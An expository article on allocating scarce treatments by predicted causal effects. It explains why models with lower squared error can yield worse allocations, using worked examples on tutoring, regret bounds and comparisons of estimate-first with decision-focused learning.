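# Why giving treatment to those with the largest predicted effects can be suboptimal: prediction error, allocation regret and proxy objectives

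## How treatments are allocated by predicted effect

Treatment allocation is the problem of deciding who gets something helpful when there is not enough for everyone. The treatment may be a drug, a vaccine dose, a discount or a place on a training course. Analysts commonly fit a statistical model that predicts how much each person would gain from the treatment, then treat people in order of predicted gain, largest first, until the budget runs out. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) describes this as the standard method, called predict-then-rank. Marketing departments use it to decide which customers get a promotion. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* describes a health programme for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, in which predicted benefit determined whom care managers contacted first.

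Suppose a school district has 1,000 pupils who are behind in maths and enough money to tutor 200 of them for a year. It wants to raise scores on the end-of-year test, which has 100 points. Tutoring helps on average, but some pupils gain much more than others. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) cites meta-analyses that found consistent gains, but also work on voluntary, on-demand schemes in which the more engaged students were sometimes the ones who benefited. The pupils who are furthest behind are therefore not necessarily the ones a tutor would help most, so the district needs to estimate how much each pupil would gain.

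### The effect that nobody observes

Each pupil has two potential outcomes for the year: Y(1), the test score with a tutor, and Y(0), the score without one. The pupil's own treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, however much data they collect, because each pupil spends the year either with a tutor or without one. Panagopoulos (2026) points out in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* that a real dataset therefore has no label against which to check a predicted effect. Other machine learning predictions can usually be checked, as when a sales forecast is compared with actual sales.

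Data can supply an average over similar pupils instead. Write X for what the district has on record about a pupil, such as age, school, attendance and last year's score. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the expected gain among pupils whose records read x. Two pupils with the same record have the same τ(x) even if one of them would gain twelve points and the other none. No rule that works from those records can tell them apart.

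The definition still involves two scores per pupil, and the data hold one. To bridge the gap, analysts make some assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded score of a tutored pupil is that pupil's Y(1), and the recorded score of an untutored pupil is Y(0). This gets shaky if "tutoring" meant three sessions a week in one school and a phone app in another.
- Overlap: at every x, some pupils get a tutor and some do not. If every pupil below 30 points had a tutor last year, there is nobody to compare them with.
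- No unmeasured confounding: among pupils with the same x, having a tutor is unrelated to the potential scores. Suppose ambitious parents both push for a tutor and help with homework, and the records contain nothing about parents. The comparison then credits the tutor with the parents' work.

Given all this, τ(x) equals a difference between two averages that the data do contain:

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x],

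where T is 1 for pupils with a tutor and 0 for the rest. A randomised trial makes the assumptions much easier to believe. If the district handed out last year's places by lottery, overlap and the absence of confounding follow from the lottery. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, also count "no interference" among the conditions that a trial meets by design, meaning that one person's treatment leaves other people's outcomes alone. That seems generous. A lottery does not stop a tutored pupil from explaining fractions to a friend.

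### Estimating the effects

The obvious estimator follows the last formula. It fits one model of test scores to the tutored pupils and another to the untutored pupils, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Each model makes its own errors, and when those errors differ, the subtraction can produce an effect that does not exist.

Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulated a case in which the estimated treatment effect varies between people although the true effect is zero for everyone. The simulation has 1,000 people and a single characteristic, running from −1 to 1. The outcome follows a jagged curve along this characteristic, and 90% of the people in the right half receive the treatment, against 10% in the left half. The curve fitted to the treated people is too smooth on the left, where few people are treated, and the curve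 fitted to the untreated people is not smooth enough on the right, where few are untreated. The estimated effect is the difference between the two curves, so their errors make it rise and fall along the characteristic.

The usual repair is the doubly robust score. Let m₁(x) and m₀(x) be the two fitted outcome models, and let e(x) be the probability that someone with record x gets the treatment. The score for one person is

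Γ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) + [(T − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))] × (Y − m_T(x)).

It begins with the subtraction and then adds a correction based on how far the model missed that person's actual outcome. Take a lottery that gave half the applicants a place, so that e(x) is 0.5, and a pupil for whom the models predict 62 with a tutor and 55 without. The plain difference is 7. If the pupil had a tutor and scored 66, the model was 4 points too low, the multiplier is 2, and the score comes to 7 + 8 = 15. A pupil with the same record who had no tutor and scored 57 gets 7 − 4 = 3. Neither number is a believable effect for that one child. What matters is their average over many similar children. If the outcome models are right, the misses average out to zero whatever e(x) is. If e(x) is right, as it is in a lottery, the correction cancels the outcome models' errors on average. Hence "doubly" robust: the average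 comes out right if either part does. (Analysts fit m and e on other people's data, so that no one's score depends on a model that has already seen that person's result.)

A second regression then predicts the scores from the characteristics, and its output is the estimate of τ(x). Statisticians call the whole procedure the DR-learner. In Kennedy's simulation, repeated 500 times, its squared bias was roughly a hundredth of that of plain subtraction. Kennedy also proved that its error is at most a constant times the error of a regression on perfect scores, plus a term that involves the product of the errors in e and m. Because that product can be small even when both models are mediocre, the resulting estimate can still be decent.

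The second regression needs a criterion, and the criterion is nearly always squared error. In *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), for example, the DR-learner is the function f that minimises the sum of (Γ − f(x))² over the sample. It may look strange to fit a model to such noisy numbers, but when the scores are right on average,

E[(Γ − f(X))²] = E[(τ(X) − f(X))²] + noise,

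and the noise term does not depend on f. Whichever f comes closest to the scores in expectation also comes closest to the true effects. The first term on the right is the mean squared error (MSE) of the effect estimates. In simulations, where the true effects are known, researchers often report its square root under the name PEHE, for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects".

### Choosing K people out of N

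The district now has a prediction for each pupil and must allocate K places among N pupils. The task is to choose the set S of K pupils that maximizes the total effect, the sum of τ(xᵢ) over S.

*Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (2025) includes a small worked example using real data on 3,541 young people aged 10 to 17, with enough school vouchers for half of them. The only characteristics used are age and sex. Ranking by estimated effect gives vouchers to all the girls aged 10 to 12, and the supply runs out partway through the 12-year-old boys.

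This way of choosing would be optimal if the true effects were known and every place cost the same. If an allocation includes a pupil with an effect of 4 points and leaves out one with an effect of 8, swapping them raises the total by 4 points at the same cost. Such a swap is available whenever an untreated pupil has a larger effect than a treated one, so, leaving ties aside, only the allocation that treats the K largest effects cannot be improved by a swap. Casacuberta and Hardt give this argument for whole groups, such as schools or age brackets, and it works the same way for individuals. They also identify the key quantity, the cutoff, which is the smallest effect among those treated in the best allocation. Allocating well means placing each pupil on the correct side of this cutoff. The district should not treat pupils with negative effects, even if that leaves places empty.

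Sorting by true effect is optimal for the problem above, so predict-then-rank falls short only when the estimates put people on the wrong side of the cutoff or when the district's real problem is different. For example, some people may cost more to treat than others. The district should then rank people by benefit per unit of cost, as *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out.

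Allocation regret measures the loss. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, define it as the total effect of the best allocation of K places minus the total effect of the allocation actually made:

Regret(S) = max over sets S′ of size K of Σ τᵢ (i in S′) − Σ τᵢ (i in S).

Both sums use true effects, and the predictions matter only because they determine the set S. Pupils whom both allocations treat cancel out, so the difference is the sum of true effects for pupils wrongly left out minus the sum for those wrongly included. Mean squared error includes every pupil's prediction error regardless of the cutoff, so a model with a lower mean squared error does not necessarily have lower regret.

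Like the individual effect, regret cannot be computed outside a simulation, because the best allocation depends on unknown effects. Casacuberta and Hardt therefore treat the group effects estimated from a full trial as the truth, draw small simulated samples from them, and check how much of the best total an allocation based on those samples would capture. One of their five trials is Tennessee's class-size experiment, which compared kindergarten classes of about 13–17 pupils with classes of about 22–25.

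### Scoring a ranking over many budgets

An example with six pupils shows how researchers score a whole ranking. Suppose tutoring would raise Ada's score by 10 points, Ben's by 8, Cal's by 6, Dee's by 4, Eli's by 2 and Fay's by 0. A model underrates Ben and ranks the pupils Ada, Cal, Dee, Ben, Eli, Fay. The table gives the total gain for each number of tutoring places, with the average gain from a lottery for comparison.

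| Places | Best order | Model's order | Lottery | Model's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With three places, selecting by predicted effect gives Dee a tutor and leaves Ben without one, so the regret is 8 − 4 = 4. With four places, both get a tutor and the mistake causes no regret.

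Plotting the model's column against the number of places gives a Qini curve, also called an uplift curve. It climbs steeply while the places go to pupils who gain a lot, then flattens. The lottery's column gives a straight line to the same endpoint. The area under the uplift curve (AUUC) is the sum of the heights, which is 134 for the model, 140 for the best order and 105 for the lottery. *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues, 2024) rescales the area so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, which gives this model 29/35, or about 0.83. Some authors use "Qini" only for the curve after subtracting the lottery line, while others use it for the raw curve.

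The subtraction matters because the raw area depends on both the quality of the ranking and the size of the average effect. In simulated trials, Xi and colleagues found a mean area of 85.0 when the treatment effect did not vary with patients' characteristics, which left nothing to rank, and 86.1 when it varied strongly. The area was 9.9 when the effect varied weakly, because those trials had the smallest average effect.

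AUTOC is the area under a different curve, the targeting operator characteristic (TOC). *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines the TOC as the average effect among the top-ranked fraction minus the average effect in the whole population. For the model's top two pupils, this is 16/2 − 5 = 3. AUTOC is about 2.1 for the model and 2.5 for the best order. The Qini coefficient, the area between the Qini curve and the lottery line, uses the same TOC values but weights each one by the fraction treated.

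The weighting affects how much a mistake's position in the ranking matters. Swapping Ada with Ben, at the top of the best order, lowers the AUUC from 140 to 138, and so does swapping Eli with Fay, at the bottom. AUTOC falls by 0.33 for the first swap but only 0.07 for the second. Yadlowsky and colleagues ran simulations to see which measure more easily detects a useful ranking. Their results favour AUTOC when only a small part of the population, around a tenth, responds to the treatment, and the Qini coefficient when effects vary across most of the population.

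Unlike regret, these measures can be estimated from real data. An analyst can take pupils from last year's lottery whose data were not used to train the model, rank them by predicted effect, and compare the average scores of the tutored and untutored pupils above each cut. Averaging the doubly robust scores of everyone above the cut estimates the same difference with less noise, and also works without a lottery if the assumptions hold.

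All the areas average over budgets. Vanderschueren and colleagues justify this by assuming that the decision-maker does not know the budget in advance and considers every size from 1 to n equally likely. The AUUC divided by n is then exactly the expected total gain. A district with 200 places for 1,000 pupils already knows its budget, so it needs the height of the curve at 20%, and a model with a larger area can still be lower at that point. With four places for the six pupils, the ranking that underrates Ben is as good as a perfect one, whatever its area.

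## Why a more accurate model can allocate worse

The argument that the model with the smallest squared error need not be the one with the smallest regret has three premises:

1. Squared error adds up everyone's prediction errors according to their size, regardless of who ends up with a place.
2. An allocation changes only when errors carry someone across the cutoff.
3. The models that analysts can fit in practice always leave some error.

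If these premises hold, training can lower the squared error by improving predictions that don't affect the allocation while worsening predictions that do. This doesn't show how often the most accurate model differs from the one that allocates best, or how much benefit is lost when they differ. Each premise also needs some qualification.

### Errors that count and errors that change a decision

Suppose the district with 200 tutoring places for 1,000 pupils gives places to pupils with predicted gains above 6 points. Gina would gain 15 points from a tutor, and the model predicts 25. Hal would gain 5, and the model predicts 7. Gina's error adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, and Hal's adds 4. But Gina would get a place even without the error, while Hal gets one only because of his. If the model is about right on everyone else, he takes that place from a pupil who would have gained more.

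Counting Gina's error does no harm if the model can reduce it without making other predictions worse. This is possible when the model is just a list of averages, one for each group of pupils, with plenty of data on every group. No group's prediction depends on another's, so the model can get them all right at once. But in a straight-line formula the same slope applies to every pupil, so a change that improves Gina's prediction may worsen Hal's. More flexible models have a milder version of this problem. They usually have a setting for how much to smooth the predictions, and analysts tend to choose the value that minimizes squared error on held-out data. That value is the best compromise for the whole population, but a different one might be better for the pupils near the cutoff.

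The premise that prediction errors matter only when they move someone across the cutoff is close to a mathematical fact. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) sets it out for a large family of problems that includes picking the top K. All possible lists of predictions fall into regions, one for each decision, and changing the predictions within a region does not change the decision. For example, doubling every prediction leaves the decision unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every prediction when the task is to fill K places. A model that overstates every pupil's gain by 20 points chooses the same 200 pupils as a perfect model, provided at least 200 pupils have something to gain. The cutoff that matters is therefore the one in the model's own ranking.

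Liu's example is a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather. A least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the switch between routes at x = 4, when it should be around x = 1. Another line fits much worse but puts the switch in the right place. Liu adds that someone collecting more data for this decision should look between x = 0 and x = 2. Observations beyond x = 4 mostly improve the fit where the choice of route is already clear.

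Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, make a similar point about treatment effects. They argue that standard estimators are fitted partly for accuracy far from the decision boundary, where it is irrelevant. That is a little too strong. If a pupil stands 9 points above the cutoff, a 3-point error doesn't change the decision, but a 12-point underestimate does. Pupils near the cutoff are easy to misplace, but little benefit is lost because whoever takes their place has a similar effect. Misplacing a pupil far from the cutoff loses more benefit but requires a large error. This partly explains Casacuberta and Hardt's finding that coarse estimates can be enough for a near-optimal allocation.

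*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) distinguishes the two tasks by their estimands, the quantities an analysis sets out to estimate. In causal effect estimation, the estimand is the number τ(x). In causal decision making, it is the best action for each person, which for the district depends only on whether τ(x) is above the cutoff. Exact estimates of τ(x) always identify the best action, but very inaccurate ones can too, and the paper shows a case where the model with the larger error makes the better decisions. Bias can be harmless for the same reason. If confounding inflates the estimates for pupils who deserve a place anyway, it does not change the allocation.

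### Two models for six customers

Vanderschueren and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with six customers and two models. The effects can be read as how much a promotion raises each customer's probability of buying something.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | |
| Model 1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00023 |
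| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00153 |

Model 1's predictions are never off by more than 0.02. Model 2's are off by 0.04 or more for four of the six customers, and its mean squared error is between six and seven times as large as model 1's. But model 2 ranks all six customers correctly, while model 1 swaps B with D and E with F. The next table gives the total true effect that each model captures.

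| Promotions | Model 1 | Model 2 (the best possible) | Loss from using model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.89 | none |

As with Ben and Dee, the swap of B and D causes a loss (0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02) only when D gets a promotion and B does not. Vanderschueren and colleagues write that model 1's ranking will lead to a suboptimal allocation whenever the company can treat only some of the customers. But it does so at only three of the five budgets that leave someone out, and the loss is never much above 5%.

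So a model with a smaller error can have a larger regret. The example is weaker evidence about models trained by least squares, because least squares easily corrects model 2's errors. Model 2's predictions are too spread out. Multiplying each one by 0.48 and adding 0.07 keeps their order and lowers the mean squared error to about 0.00005, less than a quarter of model 1's. Most training procedures can make this kind of adjustment, so a procedure that could produce model 2's ranking would usually arrive at the rescaled version, which has lower error and lower regret than model 1. A stronger case against training on squared error would require a set of candidate models in which the one with the lowest error, after every available adjustment, still allocates worse than another.

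### Why some error remains

Such cases require that error cannot be driven to zero, and there is good evidence for that.

Finite data are one obstacle. *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* works out how quickly the error of the best possible method can fall as the sample grows, in the hardest case. *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* (2022) gives the answer in terms of the number of people n, the number of characteristics d and the smoothness γ of the effect function (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it). At any given x, the error shrinks no faster than

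n^(−1/(2 + d/γ)).

With two characteristics and γ = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes 8 times as many people; with ten characteristics, the exponent is −1/7 and it takes 128 times as many. The error can fall even more slowly when the treatment probabilities and the outcomes vary too irregularly with the characteristics, because the analyst has to estimate those functions to estimate the effects. *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation* (2026) finds the same pattern for the average error across the population, and for the largest error anywhere, apart from a logarithmic factor. These are worst-case results, and a real effect function may be far easier to estimate than the hardest one of the same smoothness.

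*Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) reports a benchmark of 16 effect models on 43,200 variants of 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimates had a larger mean squared error than a prediction of zero effect for everyone. Where at least one model beat the zero prediction, 80% of the estimates had a larger error than a model that gives everyone the same effect.

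This is good evidence that large errors persist, and weaker evidence that the models allocate badly. A model that predicts zero for everyone cannot rank pupils, so the district would have to choose them by lottery. A model that predicts exactly three times each pupil's true gain allocates perfectly, even though its errors are twice the true gains and its mean squared error is four times that of the all-zero model. Probably few of the benchmark's failing estimates were exact multiples of the true effects, but its results don't show how many, so anyone who wants to know whether a model can rank pupils has to measure that directly.

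The other obstacle is that analysts often restrict the model on purpose. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, mention two reasons in medicine: measuring many variables on each patient costs money, and doctors want a rule they can interpret. A school district might want a formula that parents can check by hand. If no formula of the permitted kind matches the true effects, the model class is misspecified, and some error will remain however many pupils take part in the trial.

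### When the best-fitting line ranks people badly

Suppose the district sorts its pupils into five equal groups by last year's score, from x = 1 for the lowest scores to x = 5 for the highest. Tutoring would change the average score in these groups by 4, 4, 2, −3 and 7 points. These numbers are invented and deliberately irregular. The district will only use a model that predicts the effect as a straight line in x.

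The mean effect is 2.8. Multiplying each group's distance from the middle group by its effect and adding the results gives −8 − 4 + 0 − 3 + 14 = −1. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances, 10, gives a slope of −0.1. The line is 3.1 − 0.1x, and its predictions fall from 3.0 for group 1 to 2.6 for group 5. If there were places for only one group, the district would tutor group 1 and gain 4 points per pupil. With any rising line, it would have tutored group 5 and gained 7.

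The falling line fits only slightly better than a rising one. Its mean squared error is 10.94, while a line through the same midpoint with a slope of +0.1 has an error of 11.02, less than 1% more, and reverses the entire ranking. Rescaling helped with the six customers but cannot help here, because the falling line is already the best-fitting straight line. More data would not help either, since least squares gives a slope of −0.1 even with perfect knowledge of all five effects. In a small, noisy trial, the estimated slope would be positive almost half the time by chance, and the district would then gain 7. A larger trial makes a positive slope less likely, so at this budget it makes the expected result worse.

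The district should not necessarily use the rising line. The table gives the total gain for each budget, counting one pupil per group.

| Groups tutored | Falling line | Rising line | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 17 |

With places for two groups, the rising line adds group 4, which tutoring harms, and its total gain drops from 7 to 4. The falling line gains 8. It is still ahead at three groups but behind again at four, where a lottery would do better than either line, gaining 11.2 on average. Straight lines can produce only two rankings, and the better one depends on the budget. Least squares does not use the budget, so it chooses the same ranking in every row. To find the better ranking, the district has to decide first how many pupils to tutor, or accept an average over budgets. The falling line does slightly better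 on average over budgets of one to five groups, since its gains add up to 43 and the rising line's to 41.

Qian and Murphy described the problem in 2011, calling it a "mismatch between the loss functions", for a rule that gives each patient whichever treatment has the better predicted outcome. In their example, a characteristic X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment in the trial, and the effect of treatment is 2(X − 1/3)². This is never negative, so the best rule is to treat everyone. A straight line can express that rule, since any flat line above zero will do. But the least-squares line is 8/9 − (4/3)X. It slopes downward because the effects are largest at the far left, reaching about 3.6 at X = −1, and it falls below zero at X = 2/3. The one sixth of patients beyond that point go without a treatment that would help them. The mean outcome falls from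 4/9 (about 0.44) to 29/81 (about 0.36).

Suppose instead that the clinic has a fixed number of places and fills them in order of the same line's predictions, from left to right. If there are places for no more than a third of the patients, this is the best possible allocation, because the effects at the far left exceed all the others. This is true even though using the same line leads to wrong decisions about whom to treat when there are places for everyone.

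Frauen and colleagues state a general theorem about the first kind of decision, in which the rule is to treat everyone whose predicted effect is positive. For any neural network architecture, meaning the network's size and the arrangement of its parts, there is some true effect function for which the network with the lowest squared error gives a suboptimal treatment rule. This function depends on the architecture. A larger network might fit it well, but by the same theorem there is another function that causes the problem for the larger network. The problem does not arise if the network can represent the true effect function exactly.

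The theorem is only that bad cases exist, and these could be rare or do little harm. The proof in the appendix also has a gap, because it uses the least upper bound of a set that contains every positive constant, and such a set has no finite upper bound. Qian and Murphy's example is enough to prove the claim for straight lines. For neural networks, the claim seems very plausible and the proof may be simple to repair, but the printed argument does not quite prove it.

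The theorem also does not automatically carry over to filling K places, because different errors matter under the two rules. If the rule is to treat everyone with a predicted effect above zero, a model that understates every effect by the same amount will leave out people who should have been treated. The same error does no harm when filling K places, because it does not change the ranking. But filling K places depends on the order of the people with positive effects, which is irrelevant under the rule at zero. For the five groups of pupils, the falling line with slope −0.1 and the rising line with slope +0.1 give opposite rankings. Both predict a positive effect for every group, so under the rule at zero both lead to tutoring everyone.

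(Frauen and colleagues respond to their theorem with a training objective that weighs accuracy against the quality of the decisions.)

### How much the mismatch can cost

Large regret requires large errors somewhere. The proof is short, and follows the one that Liu gives for a wider class of decisions.

Let A be the pupils whom the model wrongly leaves out and B the pupils whom it wrongly includes. With all K places full in both allocations, A and B have the same number of members. Write τ for true effects and τ̂ for predictions. Regret is the sum of τ over A minus the sum of τ over B. The model chose B over A, so the sum of τ̂ over B is at least as large as the sum of τ̂ over A. Adding the difference between these two sums, which cannot be negative, gives

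Regret ≤ Σ (τ − τ̂) over A + Σ (τ̂ − τ) over B.

The right-hand side is at most the sum of the absolute errors in A and B, and that is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the whole population. Dividing by N,

Regret / N ≤ mean absolute error ≤ √MSE.

If the error goes to zero, regret does too. For model 1 and two promotions, the misplaced customers are B and D. The model is off by 0.02 on each, so regret can be at most 0.04. The actual regret was 0.02.

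*Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable* (2020) uses the same idea for a rule whose cutoff is zero. If the estimate has the wrong sign, zero lies between the estimate and the true value, so the loss from the wrong decision cannot exceed the estimation error.

The limit cannot be lower without further assumptions. Suppose two pupils compete for one place, with true gains of 10 and 6, and the model predicts slightly less than 8 for the first and slightly more than 8 for the second. The place goes to the second pupil, so the regret is 4, or 2 per pupil. Both prediction errors are also about 2, so regret per pupil almost equals the mean absolute error.

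The limit can still be too loose to be reassuring. Suppose the district's model has a mean absolute error of 2 points. With 1,000 pupils, the total regret is then at most 2,000 points, or 10 points for each of the 200 places, which might be more than tutoring achieves. The limit is this loose because it allows for the case where all the error is in the predictions for misplaced pupils. If the model were off by no more than 2 points for any single pupil, the limit would be 4 points per place, since at most 200 pupils can be wrongly given a place and 200 wrongly denied one.

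Tanimoto, Takenouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Minimization for Causal Inference on Large Treatment Space*, derive a version that takes the number of misplaced cases into account. They study the choice of the best k actions for one person, out of a large number of possible actions, but the algebra is the same for choosing K people:

Regret / N ≤ √(share of people misplaced × MSE).

Suppose the root mean squared error is 2 points and the model misplaces 100 of the 1,000 pupils. Regret is then at most √(0.1 × 4), or about 0.63 points per pupil, which is 3.2 points per place. Regret must be small if either the squared error or the share of people misplaced is small enough, so a model with a large squared error can still allocate well if it misplaces few enough people.

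How fast regret falls as the model improves depends on how many people are close to the boundary. Qian and Murphy prove this for rules that give each patient the better treatment. In general, their upper bound on regret is proportional to the square root of the mean squared error, so cutting the squared error to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth. If the share of patients within a distance ε of the boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, the same improvement cuts the bound to about a twentieth. If no patients are within some fixed distance of the boundary, it cuts the bound to a hundredth. They also point out that low regret does not imply a low squared error. When the best rule is to treat everyone, a model that predicts the same positive effect for everyone has zero regret, even if that effect is a million times too large.

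Liu also notes that regret never rises if every error shrinks by the same proportion. Halving all of model 1's errors, for example, makes the predictions for B, C and D equal, at 0.16, and those for E and F equal to each other. Shrinking the errors a little further makes the order correct at every budget. A model with a smaller squared error can therefore have a larger regret only if its errors have a different pattern from the other model's. Among the six customers, model 2's large errors spread the predictions apart without changing their order, while model 1's small errors changed the order. Collecting more data for the same model may or may not shrink its errors proportionally, but replacing a flexible model with a simple formula will almost certainly change their pattern.

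The guarantee also requires the error to go to zero, which more data do not ensure. For the five groups of pupils, the falling line has a mean absolute error of 2.6 points even when the district knows every group's effect exactly. Fernández-Loría and Provost write that the gap between estimating effects and making decisions should disappear with unlimited data, but in one comparison it remained with more than half a billion observations.

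## When estimating effects first is good enough or better

Predict-then-rank worked poorly for the five groups of pupils because no straight line fits their effects. The case for it is much stronger when a model can fit the true effects.

### Why the average effect is enough

The total benefit of an allocation is the sum of the tutored pupils' gains. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so tutoring a pupil with record x adds τ(x) in expectation, however widely the gains of such pupils vary. Suppose every pupil with one kind of record would gain 6 points, while half of those with another kind would gain 14 and the other half nothing. The average gains are 6 and 7, so the district should give the place to a pupil of the second kind, and it needs only the averages to decide this.

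According to Liu, problems with linear objectives are easier to handle statistically than most others because the distribution of the unknown quantity affects the best decision only through its mean. Least squares estimates that mean, so with enough data and a model that can represent τ(x), it leads to the best allocation.

Many other decisions lack this property. Suppose a canteen pays £1 for each sandwich and loses £4 for each customer it turns away. It should order enough to cover demand on 75% of days, so ordering the average demand would be wrong even if the canteen forecast that average perfectly. The district would have a similar problem if it wanted to raise the lowest score in the year group instead of the total.

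### When the model contains the truth

The main alternative is decision-focused learning, which fits a model according to how well its decisions would have turned out on the training data. Since the district cares about decisions, this might seem certain to do better. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that it does no better, and can do worse, when the model is well-specified and the sample is large. They compared three methods:

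- Estimating first: fit the model by maximum likelihood (the same as least squares if the noise follows a normal curve of constant width), then make the best decision according to the fitted model.
- Decision-focused learning: choose the model parameters whose decisions have the lowest average cost in the data.
- Sample averaging: use no model, and choose the decision with the lowest average cost in the data.

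With a well-specified model and n observations, the regret of all three methods falls in proportion to 1/n, so they differ only in how large their regret is relative to 1/n. Estimating first ranks best by stochastic dominance, followed by decision-focused learning and then sample averaging, meaning the probability of exceeding any given amount of regret is no higher with each method than with the next. A district would therefore choose to estimate first whether it mainly fears a disastrous allocation or cares about average regret.

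The proof uses the fact that, near the best decision, regret is roughly quadratic in the parameter errors, so higher variance in the estimates means more regret. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimates have the smallest variance allowed by the Cramér–Rao bound. Fitting the parameters by decision quality can only match or increase that variance.

The order reverses when the model is misspecified. The regret of sample averaging still goes to zero, because it doesn't use a model. The regret of the other two methods can level off above zero, and estimating first ends up with at least as much regret as decision-focused learning.

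Both results describe very large samples, so decision-focused learning may not be better in practice, even though every real model is at least slightly wrong. If the model is only slightly wrong, the permanent loss from estimating first may be tiny, and with a few hundred pupils the extra variance of decision-focused learning could easily cause a larger loss.

The theorem also requires the best decision to change smoothly with the parameters, but a pupil either gets a place or does not. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, cover linear objectives, where decisions jump. Their simplest example shows what decision-focused learning loses. As a treatment problem, it has one characteristic x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a treatment effect equal to x. The best rule is to treat everyone above zero. The candidate models are the lines x − θ for different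 values of θ, so a model with θ = 0.2 would wrongly leave out everyone between 0 and 0.2. The data contain each person's effect plus noise.

Suppose there is no noise. Someone at x = 0.7 has an effect of 0.7, which fits only θ = 0, so least squares finds the best rule from one observation. Decision-focused learning compares each candidate θ only by whom it would treat. If the observations closest to zero are at −0.03 and 0.05, every θ between them leads to the same decisions for everyone in the data, so this method cannot single out the right one. Hu and colleagues then added noise and simulated 500 datasets at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n with least squares and to 1/n^(2/3) with decision-focused learning. At those rates, a hundred times as much data cuts regret to a hundredth with least squares, but only to about a twentieth with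 decision-focused learning.

The person at x = 0.7 is far from the cutoff, so small errors there do not change any decision. Observing that person is still useful because it helps fit the line that predicts effects for people near the cutoff. In Qian and Murphy's example, the same mechanism caused harm, because large effects at the far left tilted the line until it fell below zero at the far right. Distant observations therefore help if the model has the right shape but can mislead if it does not. Liu makes a similar point about the step from predictions to decisions, which filters out much of the information in the data. Losing that information helps a misspecified model fit what matters, but makes a well-specified model learn more slowly.

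Hu and colleagues assume the data contain a noisy measurement of the unknown quantity itself, which makes their argument harder to apply to treatment effects. Treatment data show only the result of the action taken, a case they leave open. In a randomised trial, though, the doubly robust scores are noisy measurements of the effect that are right on average, so the argument probably carries over.

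### Why regret can shrink faster than error

Qian and Murphy's guarantee improved when few people were close to the boundary. A margin condition states that assumption in a general form. It requires that, for some constants C and α and for every small distance t,

share of people with 0 < |τ(x) − cutoff| ≤ t is at most C·t^α.

With α = 0, there is no limit on how many people can be near the cutoff. With α = 1, the limit halves whenever the distance from the cutoff halves, as happens when effects vary continuously and do not cluster around any one value. If nobody is within some distance of the cutoff, α can be arbitrarily large.

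Now suppose that the cutoff is a fixed number and that no estimate is off by more than δ. Only people whose true effects are within δ of the cutoff can end up on the wrong side. They make up at most C·δ^α of the population, and each mistake costs at most δ, so

regret per person ≤ C·δ^(1+α).

With α = 1, halving the largest error cuts this limit to a quarter. Qian and Murphy's bound falls more slowly because it uses the mean squared error, which can be small even if a few errors are large.

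For common well-specified models, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Hu and colleagues show that the regret of estimating first then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(1+α)/2). Their bound for decision-focused learning is n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate if it assumes only that the best decision rule is among the candidates. When α = 0, both rates are n^(−1/2), and estimating first has no advantage. When α = 1, the rate is n^(−1) for estimating first and n^(−2/3) for decision-focused learning, as in the simulations.

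Hu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the task was to find the cheapest route across a 5 × 5 grid. The costs of the grid's 40 links depended on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. Exact decision-focused learning was too hard to compute, so they trained with a surrogate loss, an easier objective that stands in for decision quality.

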